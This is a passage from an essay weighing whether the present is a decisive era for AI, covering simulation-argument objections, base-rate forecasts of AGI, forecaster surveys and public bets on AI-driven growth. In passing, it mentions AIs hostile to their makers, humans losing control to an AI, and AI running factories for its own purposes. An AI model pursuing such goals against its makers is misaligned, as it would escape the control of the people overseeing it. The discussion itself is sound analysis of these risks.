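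The simulation argument is still better than the one from providence. A defender of providence has to guess what an unknown purpose requires, and then guess that it requires AI in the 2020s. A simulator who wants to know what kinds of AI civilisations build has an obvious reason to simulate the people who build them. The simulation hypothesis therefore gives a reason to expect many observers at the time AI is built, whenever that is.

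One objection is that somebody had to be among the first people to work on AI. A commenter on *Updating towards the simulation hypothesis because you think about AI* points out that a man named Alex shouldn't be amazed that his name is Alex. The author replies that someone looking at the world before being born into it would have no reason to notice Alex, but would notice the people about to decide its future. Like the lottery boss's partner in Goff's example, those people stand out in advance. Being one of them is therefore a coincidence worth explaining, but a simulation is a good explanation only if somebody is reasonably likely to run one.

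### Whether anyone would run them

The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2023) asks why people or machines would bother to run such simulations in large numbers. Even for research, they might need to simulate only a small part of the world for a short time. Katja Grace, in *Are we so good to simulate*, doubts that a civilisation would run simulations just because they take few resources. It could do astronomically many such things, but its resources are finite and it will do only a few of them.

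Learning about rivals is a better motive for running simulations than curiosity about ancestors, and one commenter on *Our Reality* had never found the simulation argument plausible until reading about it. But *Our Reality* lists several ways the motive could fail. An AI might be able to predict its rivals without simulating their origins, or it might calculate that it will never meet any. The useful simulations that need the least computing power might also contain no conscious observers.

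That last possibility is especially awkward because the simulator is supposed to be saving computing power. Another commenter points out that engineers don't simulate a car molecule by molecule. A rough model of how societies build AI might likewise not need any people in it. Defenders answer that the simulator could run minds in full detail and everything else roughly. Bostrom similarly suggests that it could fill in distant or tiny objects only when somebody looks at them. These shortcuts would make the simulations feasible, but nobody yet knows whether predicting people's decisions requires conscious copies of them.

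Grace also argues that minds that are right about where they are probably outnumber deceived minds by at least a thousand to one, since a civilisation has little reason to devote more resources to deceived minds. A commenter replies with a hypothetical example in which a trillion people live before such simulations become possible, and their descendants create a billion billion minds, of which only 1 in 10,000 is a deceived simulation. That makes 100 trillion deceived minds, so 99% of the minds that believe they live in the early period are wrong. Grace's claim could therefore be true of minds in general but false of minds that seem to live now.

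### Evidence from a world that may be unreal

Any estimate of what future computers could do relies on physics that people learned by studying the world around them. If that world is a simulation, its physics may not apply to the computer that runs it, and we would then have reason to doubt the evidence used in the argument.

Bostrom replies that the argument works either way. If we are in a simulation, then simulations are possible and his third option is true. If we aren't, our evidence about computers is sound and the original reasoning applies. This is a good defence of the claim that at least one of the three options is true, but it doesn't help much with the probability of the third, which is false if we aren't in a simulation. The philosopher Jonathan Birch has criticised the argument as selectively sceptical, because it relies on our observations about computing but not on our impression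 of where we are.

Suppose a banknote carries a printed warning that 99% of notes like it are forgeries. If you know that forgers copy genuine notes exactly, you have reason to worry, because the warning is then true on every copy. Without that knowledge, you can trust the warning only if the note is genuine, in which case you don't have a forgery, because a forger could have printed anything.

A defender can say the same about simulations. As a commenter on *Our Reality* observes, a simulator who wants to learn how real civilisations build AI should copy the real laws of physics. Simulated scientists would then reach roughly the right conclusions about computers, so this objection is weaker against Tallinn's kind of simulation than against one run as a game. But we have to assume the simulator's motive before we can trust the physics, and the physics was supposed to be part of the evidence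 that simulators exist.

*Our Reality* is more vulnerable to the objection because it supposes that most cosmic details and most of human history are fake. Yet it counts the absence of visible aliens and our early place in the universe's history as evidence for its thesis. It also treats the complexity of the world as a sign that the simulator wanted accuracy, and the simplicity of physical laws as a sign that the simulator wanted to save money, though it admits that these points are in tension.

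### Expecting many simulations and knowing that there are many

Thomas (2024), in *Simulation Expectation*, tries to avoid the problem of untrustworthy evidence. Bostrom's reasoning yields a high probability of being simulated only for someone confident that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones. Thomas reports that Bostrom seems to have put the chance of that at about one in three. Evidence that they do is also hard to find, since people inside a simulation can't count the people outside. Thomas therefore asks what we should expect if we are unsimulated, because in that case we can trust what we observe.

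Suppose that, if we are unsimulated, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us, and a 10% chance that there are 100 simulated people for every unsimulated one. The expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10

Thomas proves that the odds of being simulated are then at least 10 to 1. Suppose being unsimulated in a world without simulations gets nine units of probability, and being unsimulated in a world with them gets one. Simulated people are 100 times as common as unsimulated people in the second kind of world, so being simulated gets 100 units. The total for being unsimulated is ten, so the probability of being simulated is 91%, even though an unsimulated civilisation would probably never run any simulations.

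The probability of being simulated falls from 91% to 9.9% if the 10% is the chance that simulations exist at all, without assuming that we are unsimulated. The probability of being in a world without simulations is then 90%. The remaining 10% is split evenly among 101 people, 100 of them simulated, which gives 9.9% for being simulated and 0.1% for being unsimulated in a world with simulations.

Oddly, someone who reasons this way also has to say, without learning anything about our descendants, that if we are unsimulated, there is a 99.9% chance that they won't run the simulations. Thomas could fairly ask where that confidence comes from, but Thomas's reasoning allows equally bold conclusions from very little. If unsimulated people have a one in a million chance of producing a billion simulated people each, the expected ratio of simulated to unsimulated people is 1,000, and the odds of being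 simulated are at least 1,000 to 1. Anyone who distrusts their estimates of such tiny chances has good reason to distrust the result.

Thomas argues that discovering a laboratory full of simulations could make it more likely that we are unsimulated, and reports that Bostrom and the philosopher Preston Greene have both claimed it should make us confident that we are simulated. Suppose the unsimulated world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 run no simulations. A randomly chosen world has a 1 in 10,101 chance of being the unsimulated one, but a randomly chosen world *that runs simulations* has a 1 in 101 chance. Learning that our world runs simulations would therefore make it about 100 times as likely that we are unsimulated. Harris, in *Summary*, adds that if the laboratory only appears to be running simulations, it is unclear whether the discovery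 is evidence for or against our being simulated.

### Who counts as an observer like us

All of these calculations compare us with observers in the same situation, so that situation has to be defined. Thomas defines it as living on a minor variant of twenty-first-century Earth. This definition leaves out personal details, such as what you ate for breakfast, which seem to have no bearing on whether you are simulated.

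Other details do matter, such as our belief that the universe is more than ten billion years old and mostly lifeless. A simulator would probably fake the empty parts. If "like us" means living in a universe that really is old and empty, few simulated people are like us and the expected ratio may be low. If it doesn't, the calculation omits evidence that we are unsimulated. Thomas mainly suggests counting only how the universe *appears*, since a fake sky can look as old as a real one. But then we can no longer claim simply to know how old the universe is, and Thomas defends this only tentatively. Adlam holds that nobody has to divide their confidence evenly, even among observers who are exactly alike.

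Tallinn's version also depends on how close an observer is to the arrival of superintelligence. If the number of simulated histories doubles every year until then, half of all simulated life takes place in the final year and only about one part in 1,000 more than ten years before the end. The people who heard Tallinn speak in 2012 were at least 14 years from the end, and fewer than one part in 16,000 of simulated life would take place that early. His argument should therefore have left them nearly as surprised by their position as before.

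A defender can suppose that the histories branch more slowly. If the number of histories doubles only every 30 years, being 14 years early is not unusual. But Tallinn gave no rate, and anyone who chooses one now can fit it to the date. In his talk, he gave a reason to expect observers near the arrival of superintelligence but didn't say how near.

### An important era without a rescue

Even if all these objections failed, a simulation of this kind would explain only why the era looks important, not why AI came as births were falling. A simulator who wants to know what AIs it might meet needs a fair sample of the ways civilisations produce them. If AI comes at a convenient time in 30% of unsimulated histories, it should do so in about 30% of accurate simulations too. The Bayes factor for a convenient arrival is then 0.3 / 0.3 = 1.

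The sample would also include histories in which AI kills everyone. *Our Reality* argues that these would be especially common because AIs hostile to their makers vary more than AIs that share their makers' values, so the simulator would need more examples of them. It offers this as an explanation of why humans are racing to build something so dangerous. A commenter objects that some AIs that share their makers' values will also compete for resources, so a simulator would want to know about those too. Neither the paper nor the commenter gives a reason to expect a rescue.

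Someone who ran simulations for entertainment might enjoy disasters as much as last-minute rescues, so this motive predicts as little as an unspecified purpose does. One can also find a motive to fit almost anybody's life. Bostrom suggests that very famous people may have extra reason to think they are simulated, because simulators might be most interested in them, though he calls this kind of reasoning murky. *Our Reality* argues that most people's lives are too dull for a game, and counts this in favour of a simulation for research.

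Bostrom finds no direct logical connection between his argument and belief in an all-powerful, perfectly good God. The simulators would be subject to the laws of nature in their own world and might have no interest in our welfare. *Our Reality* predicts that the simulation will stop or restart once humans either lose control to an AI or make sure they never build one. Bostrom thinks simulators might shut down any civilisation that uses too much computing power, though they could still preserve the people in it. On either account, the arrival of powerful AI would be a likely time for the world to end.

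Neither Bostrom nor Tallinn thinks people should behave very differently because of this. Tallinn points out that our choices would still affect whatever the simulators wanted to learn, and that some people exactly like us may be living in the unsimulated world, where their choices matter a great deal. Bostrom recommends brushing your teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and animals.

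## How forecasters treat claims about a critical time

Forecasters can't score the claim "this is a critical time" as right or wrong because it names no event or date. Instead, they pick an event that a critical time would make more likely and set a deadline for it. They start from how often similar events have happened, adjust that base rate for whatever is special about the present, and score the forecast once the deadline has passed.

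MacAskill and others have bet on whether American output per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. At a typical growth rate of 2% a year, that much growth takes about seven years. Output per person rose by at least 15% a year in 1941, 1942 and 1943, while the United States was arming for the Second World War, but has not done so since. Counting those three years as one burst in nearly a century of official figures suggests a chance of about 1% a year, or 7% for the seven years from 2027 to 2033.

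Suppose AI progress like that of 2026 is three times as likely if such growth is coming as if it is not. Odds of 7 to 93 then become 21 to 93, a probability of about 18%. The factor of three is invented, and forecasters disagree mostly about what it should be.

Forecasters often score the result with the Brier score, the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. Someone who said 18% scores 0.03 if there is no burst of growth and 0.67 if there is. Someone who stuck to 7% scores 0.005 or 0.86. Events with an 18% chance happen fairly often, so a single question can't show who is the better forecaster, and forecasters compare average scores over many questions instead.

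### Laplace's rule after 70 years

Growth of 15% has happened before, but artificial general intelligence (AGI) has not, at least by the definition in Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). That paper defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. Laplace's rule, which Toby Ord applied to extinction, can produce a forecast for something that has never happened. After *n* failed trials, it gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success.

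The field of AI dates from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counting each year since then as a failed trial gives 70 failures by the end of 2026, and a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, that AGI arrives in 2027. For the next *k* years together, the rule gives

P(success within *k* years) = *k* / (*n* + 1 + *k*)

which comes to 10/81, or 12%, by the end of 2036.

Those figures depend heavily on when the count begins. Davidson discusses several starting dates, and the table applies the rule to each as of the end of 2026.

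| Start of the count | Reason for starting there | Chance in 2027 | Chance by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 1 in 7,027 | 0.1% |
| 1650 | Philosophers begin trying to express reasoning in symbols | 1 in 378 | 3% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 1 in 83 | 11% |
| 1956 | Dartmouth workshop | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to a brain becomes affordable | 1 in 28 | 27% |

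The answer for 2036 varies by a factor of about 190, although everyone using the table agrees on what has happened so far.

The unit matters too, though changing it from years to months makes almost no difference now. After 840 failed months, the chance of success within the next 12 is 12/853, still 1.4%. Counting work instead of time makes a big difference. Suppose each trial is a fixed, small amount of work, and researchers do as much work in the next ten years as in the previous 70. The total number of trials then doubles by 2036, and the chance of success by that year rises from 12% to about 50%. In Davidson's 2021 calculation, counting each year of one researcher's work as a trial raised the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 71%.

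### Davidson's repair

Karnofsky relied on Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy. Davidson's main complaint about Laplace's rule is that it begins with a 50% chance of success on the first trial. Someone applying it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and because the rule's initial estimate is too high, its estimates are still too high after decades of failure.

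His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first trial. If that chance is 1/*N*, then in the simplest version the chance after *n* failures is

1 / (*N* + *n*)

Laplace's rule is the special case where *N* is 2. Davidson's preferred *N* is 300. After 70 years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/370, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 2.6%. Starting the count in 2000 raises the 2036 figure only to 3.0%, and starting in 1650 lowers it to 1.5%. The starting date matters much less than under Laplace's rule because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure.

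However, the result now depends mostly on *N*, which Davidson took from four reference classes. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, in a median time of 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, he thought a first-year chance of 1/300 was a cautious reading. Inventions that transformed work and society are rare enough to suggest a chance below 1/130. Famous mathematical conjectures had been resolved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Finally, if each of the other transformative technologies that people were working on in 2020 had a chance above 1/100, the method would predict more revolutions per decade than anyone expects. He called all four arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

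Davidson estimated a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 when he counted only years. He reached his best guess of 8% by also counting researchers' work and computing power, both of which he expected to grow quickly, and by giving a 10% weight to the possibility that AGI can't be built. Other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

This method's only input about AI's progress is that AGI hasn't arrived. Six more years without it lowered the yearly chance from 1/364 to 1/370, and the method would have produced the same small change if AI had not improved at all. Davidson said he was excluding evidence about how close AI was to AGI, and he meant his figure as a starting point for people who would then add that evidence.

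One of Davidson's reference classes is also no longer a good guide. If each conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year, a list of 100 should produce a solution about every 20 months. In 2026, by the count described earlier, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in six months, roughly 100 times the old rate. The lists differ, but not enough to explain that increase. A base rate is useful only while the process behind it stays roughly the same, and the old rate measured what human mathematicians could do before machines contributed. I wouldn't infer that AGI is 100 times as likely as Davidson thought.

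### MacAskill and the two views

Davidson's method is an example of the outside view, in which forecasters work from the record of similar cases. In the inside view, they work from the details of the case at hand, such as how fast computing power is growing and what it makes possible. MacAskill's argument that we are very unlikely to be among the most influential people ever is also an outside view, because it compares us with all other people, past and future.

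By 2025 he had moved away from that scepticism. He told the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours that he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years, and of very rapid technological change soon afterwards. Since writing his sceptical piece he had been informally checking which view made better predictions, and he thought the inside view had done better.

MacAskill's clearest example is the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In January 2020, someone taking an outside view might have noted that most outbreaks fizzle out and that life rarely changes much from one month to the next. Taking an inside view meant looking at how the virus was spreading. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every four days, more than three million have it after two months. His other examples are the arrival of the COVID vaccine, the growth of solar power, and the improvement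 of AI as companies trained larger models. He added that some of the people who reasoned this way had invested based on their views and earned far more than the market.

He also thought the evidence about AI had improved a lot. Models were doing fairly well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability they would need to speed up their own development. Researchers had documented the growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms. And investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. If spending starts at 1% of output and its share triples every two years, it reaches 81% after eight years, with almost no room left to grow. So an unusual amount of progress should happen in that short period.

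This last argument resembles counting trials by work instead of years. Believers in early AGI don't always mention that it also implies the chance per year should fall if spending reaches its limit before AGI arrives, because the fastest growth in effort will be over.

MacAskill's comparison of the inside and outside views is weaker evidence. He regretted not doing it formally, and because he didn't list the cases in advance, it is hard to know which failures he would have counted. All his examples are of things that grew quickly and kept growing. A fair test would include failed forecasts that also came from an inside view, such as Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine, which was based on population growth and the limits of farmland, and Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction. The two views also overlap, since "things that have been doubling usually double again" is a claim about similar cases.

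He also volunteered that superforecasters don't share many of his views, which is another reason for caution. Superforecasters are people who have made unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and they tend to start from base rates. He told 80,000 Hours that the next five or ten years "really are a special time", but he did not make the much larger claim that we live at the most influential time there will ever be.

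### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and the year in which they expected this, assuming that it happens (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

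The institute's definition of AGI is demanding. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100, and the median year, if it does, was 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These median years leave out the 20% chance that the panel doesn't agree this century. Combining the experts' 80% with their estimates of timing gives about a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so their even-odds date is after 2050. These figures are approximate because the medians come from separate questions.

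Scott Alexander expects AGI much sooner. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander (2026) puts the chance at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. But he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which is easier than outperforming a top professional in every one of them and doesn't require a panel to agree that it has happened. Some of the gap between 2034 and the 2050s therefore comes from different definitions. The forecasts also differ in substance, because Alexander relies mainly on the trend in METR's time horizons and gives only a little weight to the outside view.

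Superforecasters may disagree with MacAskill about the next five years, but their answers are far from his old prior. The panel also rated AI on a scale of technological importance devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Superforecasters gave a 31.5% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, and experts gave 35%. A technology as important as farming would make this a decisive period by most people's standards, although a later period could still matter more.

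### How earlier forecasts scored

The same institute held a forecasting tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores them on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

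The superforecasters made the larger mistake on AI, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored far higher than forecasters expected on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (dozens of academic subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). This supports MacAskill's suspicion that base rates had misled careful people about AI. But the three results are close to a single piece of evidence, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have been wrong about all three.

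Later forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares survey predictions with that year's results. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a test of hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters had evidently learned from 2022, though all three forecasts were too low.

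The 2026 panel may be repeating the earlier mistake of underestimating AI progress. In April, the longest tasks that AI could complete with 80% reliability would have taken a person an hour and a half. The median expert predicted that this length would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The median expert expected eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. If the length at 80% reliability has kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR's trend for 50% reliability has, it reached eight hours around October 2026.

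A forecaster can underestimate test scores and still be right that companies will take decades to hand over whole jobs, so 2050 isn't necessarily too late also. American productivity figures so far suggest slow change. But the panel answered before most of the mathematical results of 2026, so its next answers may be different.

Forecasters who use the inside view also revise their dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks the forecasts of researchers at the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic moved their dates for AGI later, and in 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again. Forecasters should change their minds as evidence comes in, but dates that move in both directions within two years shouldn't be treated as precise.

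*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "Automated Coder" as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is much clearer than "critical time", but it describes a choice that no company is likely to face, so people could still argue about whether an AI had met it. Two sides making a bet usually have to define the event more strictly.

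### Three wagers

A bet's stakes imply a probability at which neither side expects to gain. Someone who risks $1 to win $4 comes out ahead on average if the chance of winning is above 1 in 5, and the other bettor comes out ahead if it is below that. The table shows this break-even probability for two bets and one offer, treating deBoer's offer as a bet at even stakes.

| Bet | What would have to happen | Deadline | Stakes for and against | Break-even |
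|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and others against Moll and Ho | US output per person rises at least 15% within a year | End of 2033 | $60,000 to $240,000 | 20% |
| deBoer's offer to Alexander | At least one of 17 economic measures leaves its "normal" range | 14 February 2029 | $5,000 each | 50% |
| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output reaches four times its 2024 level, or falls to half | End of 2044 | $1,000 to $5,000 | 17% |

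The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the first bet in August 2026, on terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. To win, the fast-growth side needs one quarter in which output per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached up to a year earlier. The comparison is with an earlier peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as persons, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

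The 20% is a dividing line, not anyone's forecast. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher, and Moll thinks it is lower. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes the disagreement as genuine and favors Moll's side.

If the fast-growth side wins, it will be strong evidence that AI is changing the world on an unusual scale. Suppose growth of 15% has a 30% chance of coming by 2033 if AI is going to settle humanity's future this century, and a 2% chance if it isn't. Seeing that growth would then give a Bayes factor of 15 in favour of a decisive century. If the deadline passes without it, the factor is 0.70/0.98, or about 0.7, which is only weak evidence against one, so Moll could collect his money in 2034 without having shown that the century is ordinary. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance would remain with any others that made the growth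 fairly unlikely on both views.

DeBoer proposed the bet in February 2026. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists his 17 conditions for a normal economy on 14 February 2029. Unemployment must be no higher than 18%. The economy must not have shrunk by more than 30% or grown by more than 35%. No official occupational category can have lost half its jobs. The ranges are very wide, but deBoer loses if a single condition fails.

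Alexander declined the three-year bet. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he replied that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s, that large economic effects might take a few years more, and that he would take the same bet for 2036. DeBoer was unimpressed and complained, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), that people make extravagant claims about AI and retreat to longer periods when someone presses them. The two had not agreed on terms by 18 February.

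That complaint may be fair to executives who predict mass unemployment within a couple of years, but it isn't fair to Alexander. In the forecasts he published that June, he gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 25% chance that AI would be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within three years of becoming able to do 90% of them. If the two are independent, the chance of both is about 6%, and even then the change might not be complete until 2030. He therefore had good reason to want a later deadline.

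On Manifold, where people bet with play money, traders gave deBoer a 61% chance of meeting all his conditions. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, gave him about 60%, but expected many or all of his benchmarks to be broken within six or eight years. Both Kling and the traders worried about the condition on occupations, which doesn't say how narrow a category can be. If small categories count, deBoer could lose because half of all translators had lost their jobs. Traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* thought this condition was the most likely to fail, though they gave it a 71% chance of holding.

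If deBoer lost, the strength of the evidence for a decisive period would therefore depend on which of his conditions failed. A collapse in translation would be very weak evidence, while growth above 35% in three years, or more than 10% a year, would be strong evidence. A war or a pandemic, rather than AI, could also break his conditions, and deBoer said in a comment on Kling's post that he had found it hard to set thresholds that would rule this out. If deBoer won, Alexander would have no reason to change his mind, since he expected the large effects later.

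The third bet runs longer, for 20 years. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan explains that he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect. Karnofsky expects something dramatic but doesn't know whether it will be good or bad, so he wins if world output either quadruples or halves. Quadrupling would require average growth of 7.2% a year, about twice the recent rate. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. Caplan is both a party to the bet and its judge, and he has promised to count "weird" production, such as factories that AI systems run in space for their own purposes.

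Of the three, this bet comes closest to the idea of a decisive period, because a catastrophe can be as decisive as a boom. It also has the most natural break-even point, 17%. That happens to match the one in six chance that Karnofsky calculated in 2021 for a chain of events ending in a stable galactic civilisation, though quadrupled output is much easier to reach. A win for Caplan would be evidence against an early transformation by AI, but it would be little evidence about the second half of the century.

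Bets are an awkward measure of belief in extreme outcomes because people who expect those outcomes have less reason to bet on them. Karnofsky can't collect if everyone is dead, and $40,000 may matter less in a world that has suddenly become much richer. Caplan's *Another End-of-the-World Bet* describes a way to bet on human extinction, in which the optimist pays first and the pessimist pays back a larger sum if the world survives. Caplan made such a bet in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky has to pay if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030.

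None of these bets tests whether history has a purpose. In such a test, the two sides would expect different results because one of them believed in a purpose, but MacAskill and Moll disagree only about what AI will do to the economy. A believer in providence and a believer in ordinary causes could both accept 20% as the chance of explosive growth, and the result would then favour neither of them. Karnofsky's terms clearly show the difference between importance and purpose. He wins the same $5,000 whether AI makes the world four times as rich or half as rich, but someone who thinks AI was sent to rescue humanity could not be equally pleased with both outcomes.
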